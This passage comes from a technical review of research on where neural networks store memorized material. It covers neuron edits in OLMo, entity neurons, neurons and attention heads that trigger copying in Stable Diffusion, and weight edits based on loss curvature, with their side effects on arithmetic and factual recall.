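Editing and silencing changed the same neurons, but silencing them left 72% of the passages recoverable. The neurons' original contributions were therefore not essential in most cases. The edit worked by making the neurons suppress certain words, and the model often failed to produce those words in other sentences too.

The advantage over REVS did not extend to the other models. With up to five changes, 90% of the passages stayed recoverable in OLMo-1B, 73% in SmolLM-360M and 58% in Llama2-7B, compared with 36%, 14% and 14% for REVS. Side effects also grew with the number of passages edited. After edits for 50 passages, perplexity in OLMo-7B had risen by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100 passages, the increase averaged 53 and ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits.

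About 91% of Hakimi and colleagues' edits were in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, whereas Stoehr and colleagues found the strongest signs of memorization in low layers, as did Eichin and colleagues. These results may be compatible, because Hakimi and colleagues searched for neurons that favor the next word, and late layers are close to the point where the model chooses it. The low layers process the opening that triggers the memorized passage.

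### Recalling facts about a person or place

A model can also know a fact without being able to recite any passage that states it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, treats knowing facts and memorizing passages separately, although memorizing a passage implies memorizing the facts in it in some form. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other entity across many prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six layers for 198 of 200 entities. Reversing and tripling the activation of Barack Obama's neuron cut a recall score for facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar interventions selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 entities. The researchers also took 109 questions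 the model could answer and replaced the name in each with "X". When they activated the missing entity's neuron, a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63% of the questions, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. Misspellings and translations usually led to the same neuron, so it probably identifies the entity, and later layers supply the facts. Some related entities, such as Troy and Helen of Troy, share a neuron. The causal evidence was weaker in the other models. Single neurons may be more useful for entities than for passages because a famous name appears in thousands of different sentences that all require the same knowledge, while reciting a memorized passage requires dozens of words in one exact order.

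### Neurons that trigger copied pictures

Stable Diffusion creates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. The caption guides this process through cross-attention layers, which connect parts of the image to words. Different starting noise leads to different images for most captions, but for a memorized caption the model produces nearly the same image every time. It may copy a training picture exactly (verbatim memorization) or reproduce its composition with some details changed (template memorization).

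In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible for memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 memorized captions. They measured memorization by how similar the first denoising step was across different starting noise. Their method, NeMo, first silences neurons whose activation for a memorized caption is more than five standard deviations from their average for ordinary captions, then lowers this threshold until the similarity falls to a normal level. It then switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps silencing only those that bring the memorized image back when switched on.

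NeMo found a median of 4 neurons for verbatim captions and 21 for template captions. Silencing one neuron was enough to stop memorized output for 28 of the verbatim captions, and silencing five or fewer was enough for two-thirds of them. But about a third of the template captions involved 50 or more neurons. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that spreading memorization over more neurons allows the images from template captions to vary more.

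Unlike the search for critical neurons in image classifiers, this study included a random control. For verbatim captions, the median similarity between the generated images and the training pictures was 0.83. It fell to 0.09 when the researchers silenced the selected neurons, but only to 0.80 when they silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Silencing up to 750 neurons did not significantly reduce image quality for ordinary captions.

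One of these neurons can be involved in copying more than one picture. Two neurons in the first layer NeMo searched, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out.

An experiment with the captions supports this. Adding four random tokens to each caption also reduced the similarity to 0.09. The unchanged network still contained everything it needed to copy the picture, but the altered caption no longer triggered the copying. Silencing a neuron that carries information from the caption could work similarly.

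### A few attention heads

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, found the same effect at a coarser level. For each cross-attention head, they compared where it attends with the real caption and with an empty one. If *A_c* and *A_u* are the two attention maps, written as vectors, the head's score is

$$S = 1 - \cos(A_c, A_u).$$

A high score means the caption strongly changes what the head does. A few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers had unusually high scores for memorized captions, while scores for ordinary captions were more even.

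In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lian and colleagues suppressed the caption-dependent part of the output from the three highest-scoring heads in each of those four layers. The average similarity to the training pictures fell from 0.51 to 0.16, and a score for how well the images matched their captions fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Suppressing heads in all 12 later layers worked less well. Similarity fell only to 0.22, and the caption score fell much more, to 0.19. For 500 ordinary captions, the suppression in the early layers hardly changed the results.

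The selected heads contained 61% of the neurons that NeMo had identified, and 77% of those in the first four layers. Choosing three of the eight heads in each of these layers at random would capture 37.5% on average, so the overlap there is about twice what chance would give, which supports both searches. But the selection is fairly broad, at 12 of the 32 heads in these layers, and suppressing random heads also reduced copying moderately. Suppressing early heads may also look more effective simply because they come first, as with the layer swaps in text classifiers.

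It is unclear how far these findings apply to newer image generators. When Lian and colleagues tried the same 500 captions on Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 produced images with a similarity above 0.30. Suppressing heads reduced the average similarity for those 32 from 0.34 to 0.22, but adding random tokens to the captions reduced it almost as much, to 0.23.

### What deletion can prove about storage

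A deletion test with a random control can show that a model needs certain neurons to reproduce an item from a given prompt. To show that those neurons store the item, researchers would also have to rule out that the neurons only recognize the prompt or pass information along. NeMo's value-layer neurons probably don't store images, because each has only 768 incoming weights, too few to hold the details of several 512-by-512-pixel pictures.

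The result also depends on how hard the experimenter tries to recover the item. After up to five edits per passage, OLMo-7B still reproduced 14.5% of the passages with greedy decoding, but 24.5% were recoverable from at least one of the 21 continuations. On a subset of 100 passages, using 76 continuations instead of 21 raised the recoverable share from 25% to 29%. A different opening might recover still more, so Hakimi and colleagues claim to have reduced reproduction, not to have removed the information.

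Failure to delete an item is just as hard to interpret. The search may have missed the important neurons, or other neurons may be able to replace them, as with single layers in image classifiers.

Retraining a model after deleting the neurons would better test whether they stored a passage. If they did, the model should need about as much training to relearn the passage as a model that had never seen it. If they only triggered recall, a little training on the opening should bring back the rest. None of these deletion experiments made that comparison.

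In Stable Diffusion 1.4, many exact copies can fairly be attributed to a few neurons. This is less true of template copies, and there is little evidence that individual passages in language models have their own small sets of neurons. Neurons may also be the wrong unit to search for. Methods that use loss curvature to remove memorized text look for directions in weight space instead.

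## Are directions in weight space a better place to look than neurons?

Directions in weight space work better than neurons for suppressing memorized material in bulk. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a language model by removing the directions that least affected its average loss over many examples. The edited model recited only about 3% of its memorized passages, even though the method did not use a list of passages to forget. But the edit also damaged arithmetic and factual recall, so it may separate common from rare uses of a network, whether or not the rare ones are memorized.

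### Curvature in the input and in the weights

Moving along a direction in weight space means changing many weights together in fixed proportions. Loss curvature describes how fast the slope of the loss changes along that direction. Near a minimum, where the slope is almost zero, moving the weights a distance *d* raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,k\,d^2,$$

where *k* is the curvature. If *d* is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 when the curvature is 100 and by 0.005 when it is 1. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them.

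We can also measure curvature by keeping the weights fixed and changing the pixels of one image. This gives a score for each example, but it doesn't show which weights are responsible. Curvature in the weights can identify parts of the network that we could remove.

### Scoring examples by input curvature

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, scored each training image by the sum of the squared eigenvalues of its input Hessian *H*. They avoided calculating the Hessian itself by using random vectors *v* whose entries are +1 or −1:

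$$\text{Tr}(H^2) = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|Hv\|^2, \qquad Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hv) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

This requires only the gradient at the image and at slightly altered copies of it.

They averaged the score over all training epochs because curvature rises until the network begins to overfit, then falls as growing margins flatten the loss. The margin is the correct class's lead in logits. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of the correct class. This is 0.25 when the logits are tied but only 0.007 when the margin is 5. By the end of training, a network can therefore have low curvature around an image it memorized.

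The scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Because all the entries are positive, even two unrelated lists of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so these values are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The baseline is lower here because a few scores are much larger than the rest, but a correlation would still be more informative.

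Deliberately mislabeled images provide a clearer test. With 10% of labels wrong, input curvature separated mislabeled from clean images with an AUC of 0.999 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100. Counting the units needed to flip a prediction had given an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, but in a different network.

Some images with high curvature were mistakes in the original datasets. Without weight decay, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels, such as one picture labeled both "folding chair" and "rocking chair". If two copies are identical, no network can fit both labels, so their high scores reflect the conflict rather than successful memorization.

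### Cheaper scores, and a limit

A faster score uses the gradient instead of the curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (ICLR 2026), Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues add up the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each image during training. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, supplies this with almost no extra computation. They also stop early, when the overall size of the weights peaks. The score is about 140 times faster to calculate than input curvature and takes up to 100,000 times less computation than the leave-one-out score.

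An even simpler score, which Ravikumar, in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, had proposed earlier, adds up the loss on each example during training. Papernotes' summary of the sample-gradient paper gives the correlation of all three with the leave-one-out score:

| Score | Relative cost | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input curvature | 14 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Cumulative loss | 1 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
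| Cumulative gradient | 0.1–0.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The loss alone agrees best, so the second derivative seems to add little. All three scores are high for examples that the network takes a long time to learn, which may be most of what they detect. The scores also depend on training details. In the same summary, when 10% of CIFAR-100 labels are wrong, input curvature detects them with an AUC of 0.99, far above the 0.84 that Garg and colleagues reported.

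In image generators, input curvature is less useful for judging single examples. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained generators on small sets of faces and ImageNet pictures. With faces, average curvature on held-out images diverged from that on training images at about the time copying began to accelerate. With ImageNet pictures, the loss on held-out images kept falling as copying increased, so the loss alone would not have revealed the copying. But when a model had copied all its training images, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

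Bathula's *On the Geometry of Memorization* reports that structured and random labels both produce large second-order variation in hidden representations, so the total amount would not distinguish the two. But with random labels, the variation is concentrated in sparse, sharp spikes.

### Why a sharp memory looks flat on average

Merullo and colleagues measured curvature in the weights, averaged over many examples. Memorization goes with low curvature in this average, although it goes with high curvature in single examples.

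Suppose a network has memorized 1,000 examples, each along its own direction in weight space. Along each of these directions, the loss on one example has a curvature of 100 and the loss on the other 999 has none, so the average curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Suppose all 1,000 examples also share a direction, along which the loss on each has a curvature of 1. The average curvature along the shared direction is then 1, ten times that of a memorized direction, even though each example's loss is a hundred times less curved along the shared direction than along its own.

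The argument assumes that each memorized example uses a different direction. If ten of the 1,000 examples were copies of one passage, the average curvature along their common direction would be 10 × 100/1,000 = 1, the same as for the shared direction. Language models often memorize text because it is repeated, so the edit might leave a heavily repeated passage memorized.

### How the edit works

The full Hessian is too large to calculate. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its Hessian would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices:

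$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

Here *a* is the list of activations entering the layer and *g* is the gradient of the loss at its output. The covariance matrices of *a* and *g* are computed without subtracting the means. For the gradients, the researchers drew labels from the model's predictions, so they needed no correct labels. They used about 20 million tokens of text.

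Let *v_j* be the eigenvectors of *A*, with eigenvalues *μ_j*, and *u_i* those of *G*, with eigenvalues *λ_i*. Each pair defines one direction in weight space, the matrix *u_i v_j*ᵀ, and its approximate curvature is the product *λ_i μ_j*. The researchers call this product curvature mass. They sorted the pairs by mass, kept the highest until these made up a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest:

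$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{kept}} \left(u_i^\top W v_j\right) u_i v_j^\top.$$

Keeping 60% of the mass can mean removing most of the directions. For example, if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for *G* and 4 and 1 for *A*, the four pairs have masses 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first pair has 72% of the total, so a target of 60% deletes the other three.

### Recitation before and after

Before editing the model, the researchers tested whether memorized text and other text activate different directions, using the eigenvectors of *A*. At the input to the fully connected layer in layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. These are moderate differences between averages. Ordinary text also activates the low-curvature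 directions, so removing them is likely to do some harm.

They then edited two of the three weight matrices in the fully connected block of each layer from 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature mass. In the main test, the model saw 64 tokens of a memorized passage and had to produce the next 48. In a second test, it had to supply the last eight tokens of famous quotations.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns which individual weights to switch off to raise the loss on a list of memorized passages while keeping the loss on other text low. They also compared it with removing the directions with the smallest singular values, which requires no data.

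| OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

None of the tested passages was on BalancedSubnet's list, but they came from the same collection as the passages on it. The quotations came from outside that collection, and BalancedSubnet left most of them intact. When it did suppress a passage, it often made the model repeat the word "measure". After the curvature edit, the model usually still produced fluent text. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model continued almost correctly but placed Privet Drive in London.

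The curvature edit involved some supervision, because the researchers used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly. It also raised perplexity by 20%. In the smaller OLMo-2 1B, it removed more quotations than BalancedSubnet (28% remained, compared with 57%) but raised perplexity more.

In an exact-match test like this one, a small error rate per token is enough to stop a model from reciting most long passages. But a model with independent errors on 5% of tokens would still complete 66% of eight-token quotations, so the fall to 16% indicates heavier disruption. Some recall survived. The average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens when the researchers shifted the prompts, and they do not claim to have fully removed the memories.

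The results for images are stronger. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized, then edited the fully connected layers in the first and last of its 12 blocks. The edit cut the share of random labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Accuracy rose from 10.5% to 66.5% on the images with random labels, measured against their true labels, and from 67.0% to 71.7% on unseen images. The singular-value edit was as effective at stopping the model from reproducing random labels, but it raised accuracy on unseen images only to 67.8%.

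### Arithmetic and facts suffer

The edited language model kept most of its ability to reason about information in the prompt but lost much of its arithmetic ability and some of its factual knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent for OLMo-2 7B.

| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
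| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, correctly finding that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. It then added these numbers and got 220 instead of 260.

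The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points.

### Narrow directions or a blunt cut?

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialized weight directions that few other tasks use. In support of this, simple sums and trivia questions activated the low-curvature directions relatively strongly, while science questions that supplied the relevant fact did not. The tasks with the strongest relative activation in those directions also lost the most accuracy.

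Removing low-curvature directions could also be a crude edit that harms anything requiring precision. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, concedes that the edit can be heavy-handed. In the 7B model, the singular-value edit, which ignores curvature, suppressed recitation about as well as the curvature-based edit. The researchers also report no control in which they removed random directions until perplexity rose by the same amount, so we can't tell how much of the damage to arithmetic comes from removing low-curvature directions in particular.

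A purely indiscriminate cut doesn't fit all the results, though. In one set of multiple-choice exams, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics but stayed at about 26% on computer science. The recovery of true labels in the vision transformer is weaker evidence, since the true class probably ranks second for a mislabeled image and almost any damage could move it to first. But accuracy on unseen images also rose by almost five points, which indiscriminate damage should not cause.

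Averaging curvature across examples may explain why an edit that removes memorized text can also remove a general skill. In the invented example, suppose 50 of the 1,000 examples require addition and share a direction with a curvature of 1. The average curvature along that direction is 0.05, below the 0.1 along a memorized example's direction. The edit would remove addition first, even if the model can add numbers it has never seen together. Low average curvature is then a sign that few examples use a direction, and that direction could be used for a memorized passage, a rare fact or a general rule.

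If this is right, the choice of examples used to measure curvature should affect what the edit removes. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether including more arithmetic examples would protect the model's arithmetic ability, but later work on image classifiers found that the results depended strongly on the data.

### Exact curvature in smaller networks

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It uses a 20-layer residual network small enough to calculate each layer's Fisher information matrix exactly. This matrix measures the average curvature that K-FAC approximates.

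The researchers first added 500 images of random pixels with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set. In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so directions with the highest curvature gave nearly full accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the random images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no number of directions could separate the two.

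When 10% of the labels on real photographs were wrong, the outcome depended on which images were used to measure curvature. With only correctly labeled images, cutting directions across the whole network made it begin to ignore the wrong labels. With mislabeled images included, this separation between memorization and generalization broke down, though some individual layers still showed it. This seriously limits the method on ordinary datasets, because the cleanest separation requires knowing in advance which labels are right.

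Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributed to the curvature in the first layer. The random-pixel images contributed mainly to the flattest directions, as the averaging argument predicts. But the ratio between the contributions of mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs was the same from the sharpest directions to the flattest. So averaging alone doesn't explain why the cut affects mislabeled photographs more. Their smaller margins may be part of the reason.

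In another experiment, a small transformer had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to do this for new rules, then lost some of that ability as it memorized the rules in its training set. Keeping only the high-curvature directions in one fully connected layer restored about half of the lost ability. Doing the same in any other layer made the transformer worse on both new and memorized rules.

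A linear model shows how useful information can get lost in the cut. Each of *n* training examples has *r* useful features and a "barcode" of *d* random numbers with variance 1, which the model can use to fit label noise. Deleting the barcode after training reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

$$\frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

times the variance of the label noise. With 1,010 examples, 10 useful features and 250 barcode numbers, this is about a third. But a cut based on the data can find a useful feature only if its variance exceeds

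$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}},$$

which is 1.5 in this case. Weaker features mix with the barcode, and removing one removes some of the other. When few labels are wrong, the model does best with no cut at all.

### More selective cuts

One way to limit the damage is to intervene only at certain words. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared a model's predictions with those of a reference model that had seen less of the memorized text. In a memorized sentence containing a phone number, both models might predict the word "is", but the reference model would not predict the digits. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, 10% of the positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the model's total advantage over the reference model. Their method uses a probe to detect such positions, changes the activations only there, and leaves the weights unchanged.

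Bernstein and colleagues tried to erase single examples by reversing the logic of the bulk edit. They calculated the Fisher matrix for one training image and removed its sharpest directions, which matter most to that image. Mislabeled images lost their training label more easily than clean ones, and the network then gave them their true label more often than the wrong one it had been trained on. The edits barely affected other images. After they removed nine directions for one mislabeled image, the network still gave 99.8% of the wrong labels in the training set, and test accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 72.4%. Random-pixel images were harder to separate, and removing nine directions for one of them lowered accuracy on the whole group from 100% to 75.6%.

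For mislabeled images, this comes close to the selective erasure that localization requires. Small margins could still explain why these images flip more easily than clean ones, but they don't explain why the other wrong labels remain. But each direction can involve every weight in a layer, so erasing a label this way doesn't show that the network stored it in only a few weights.
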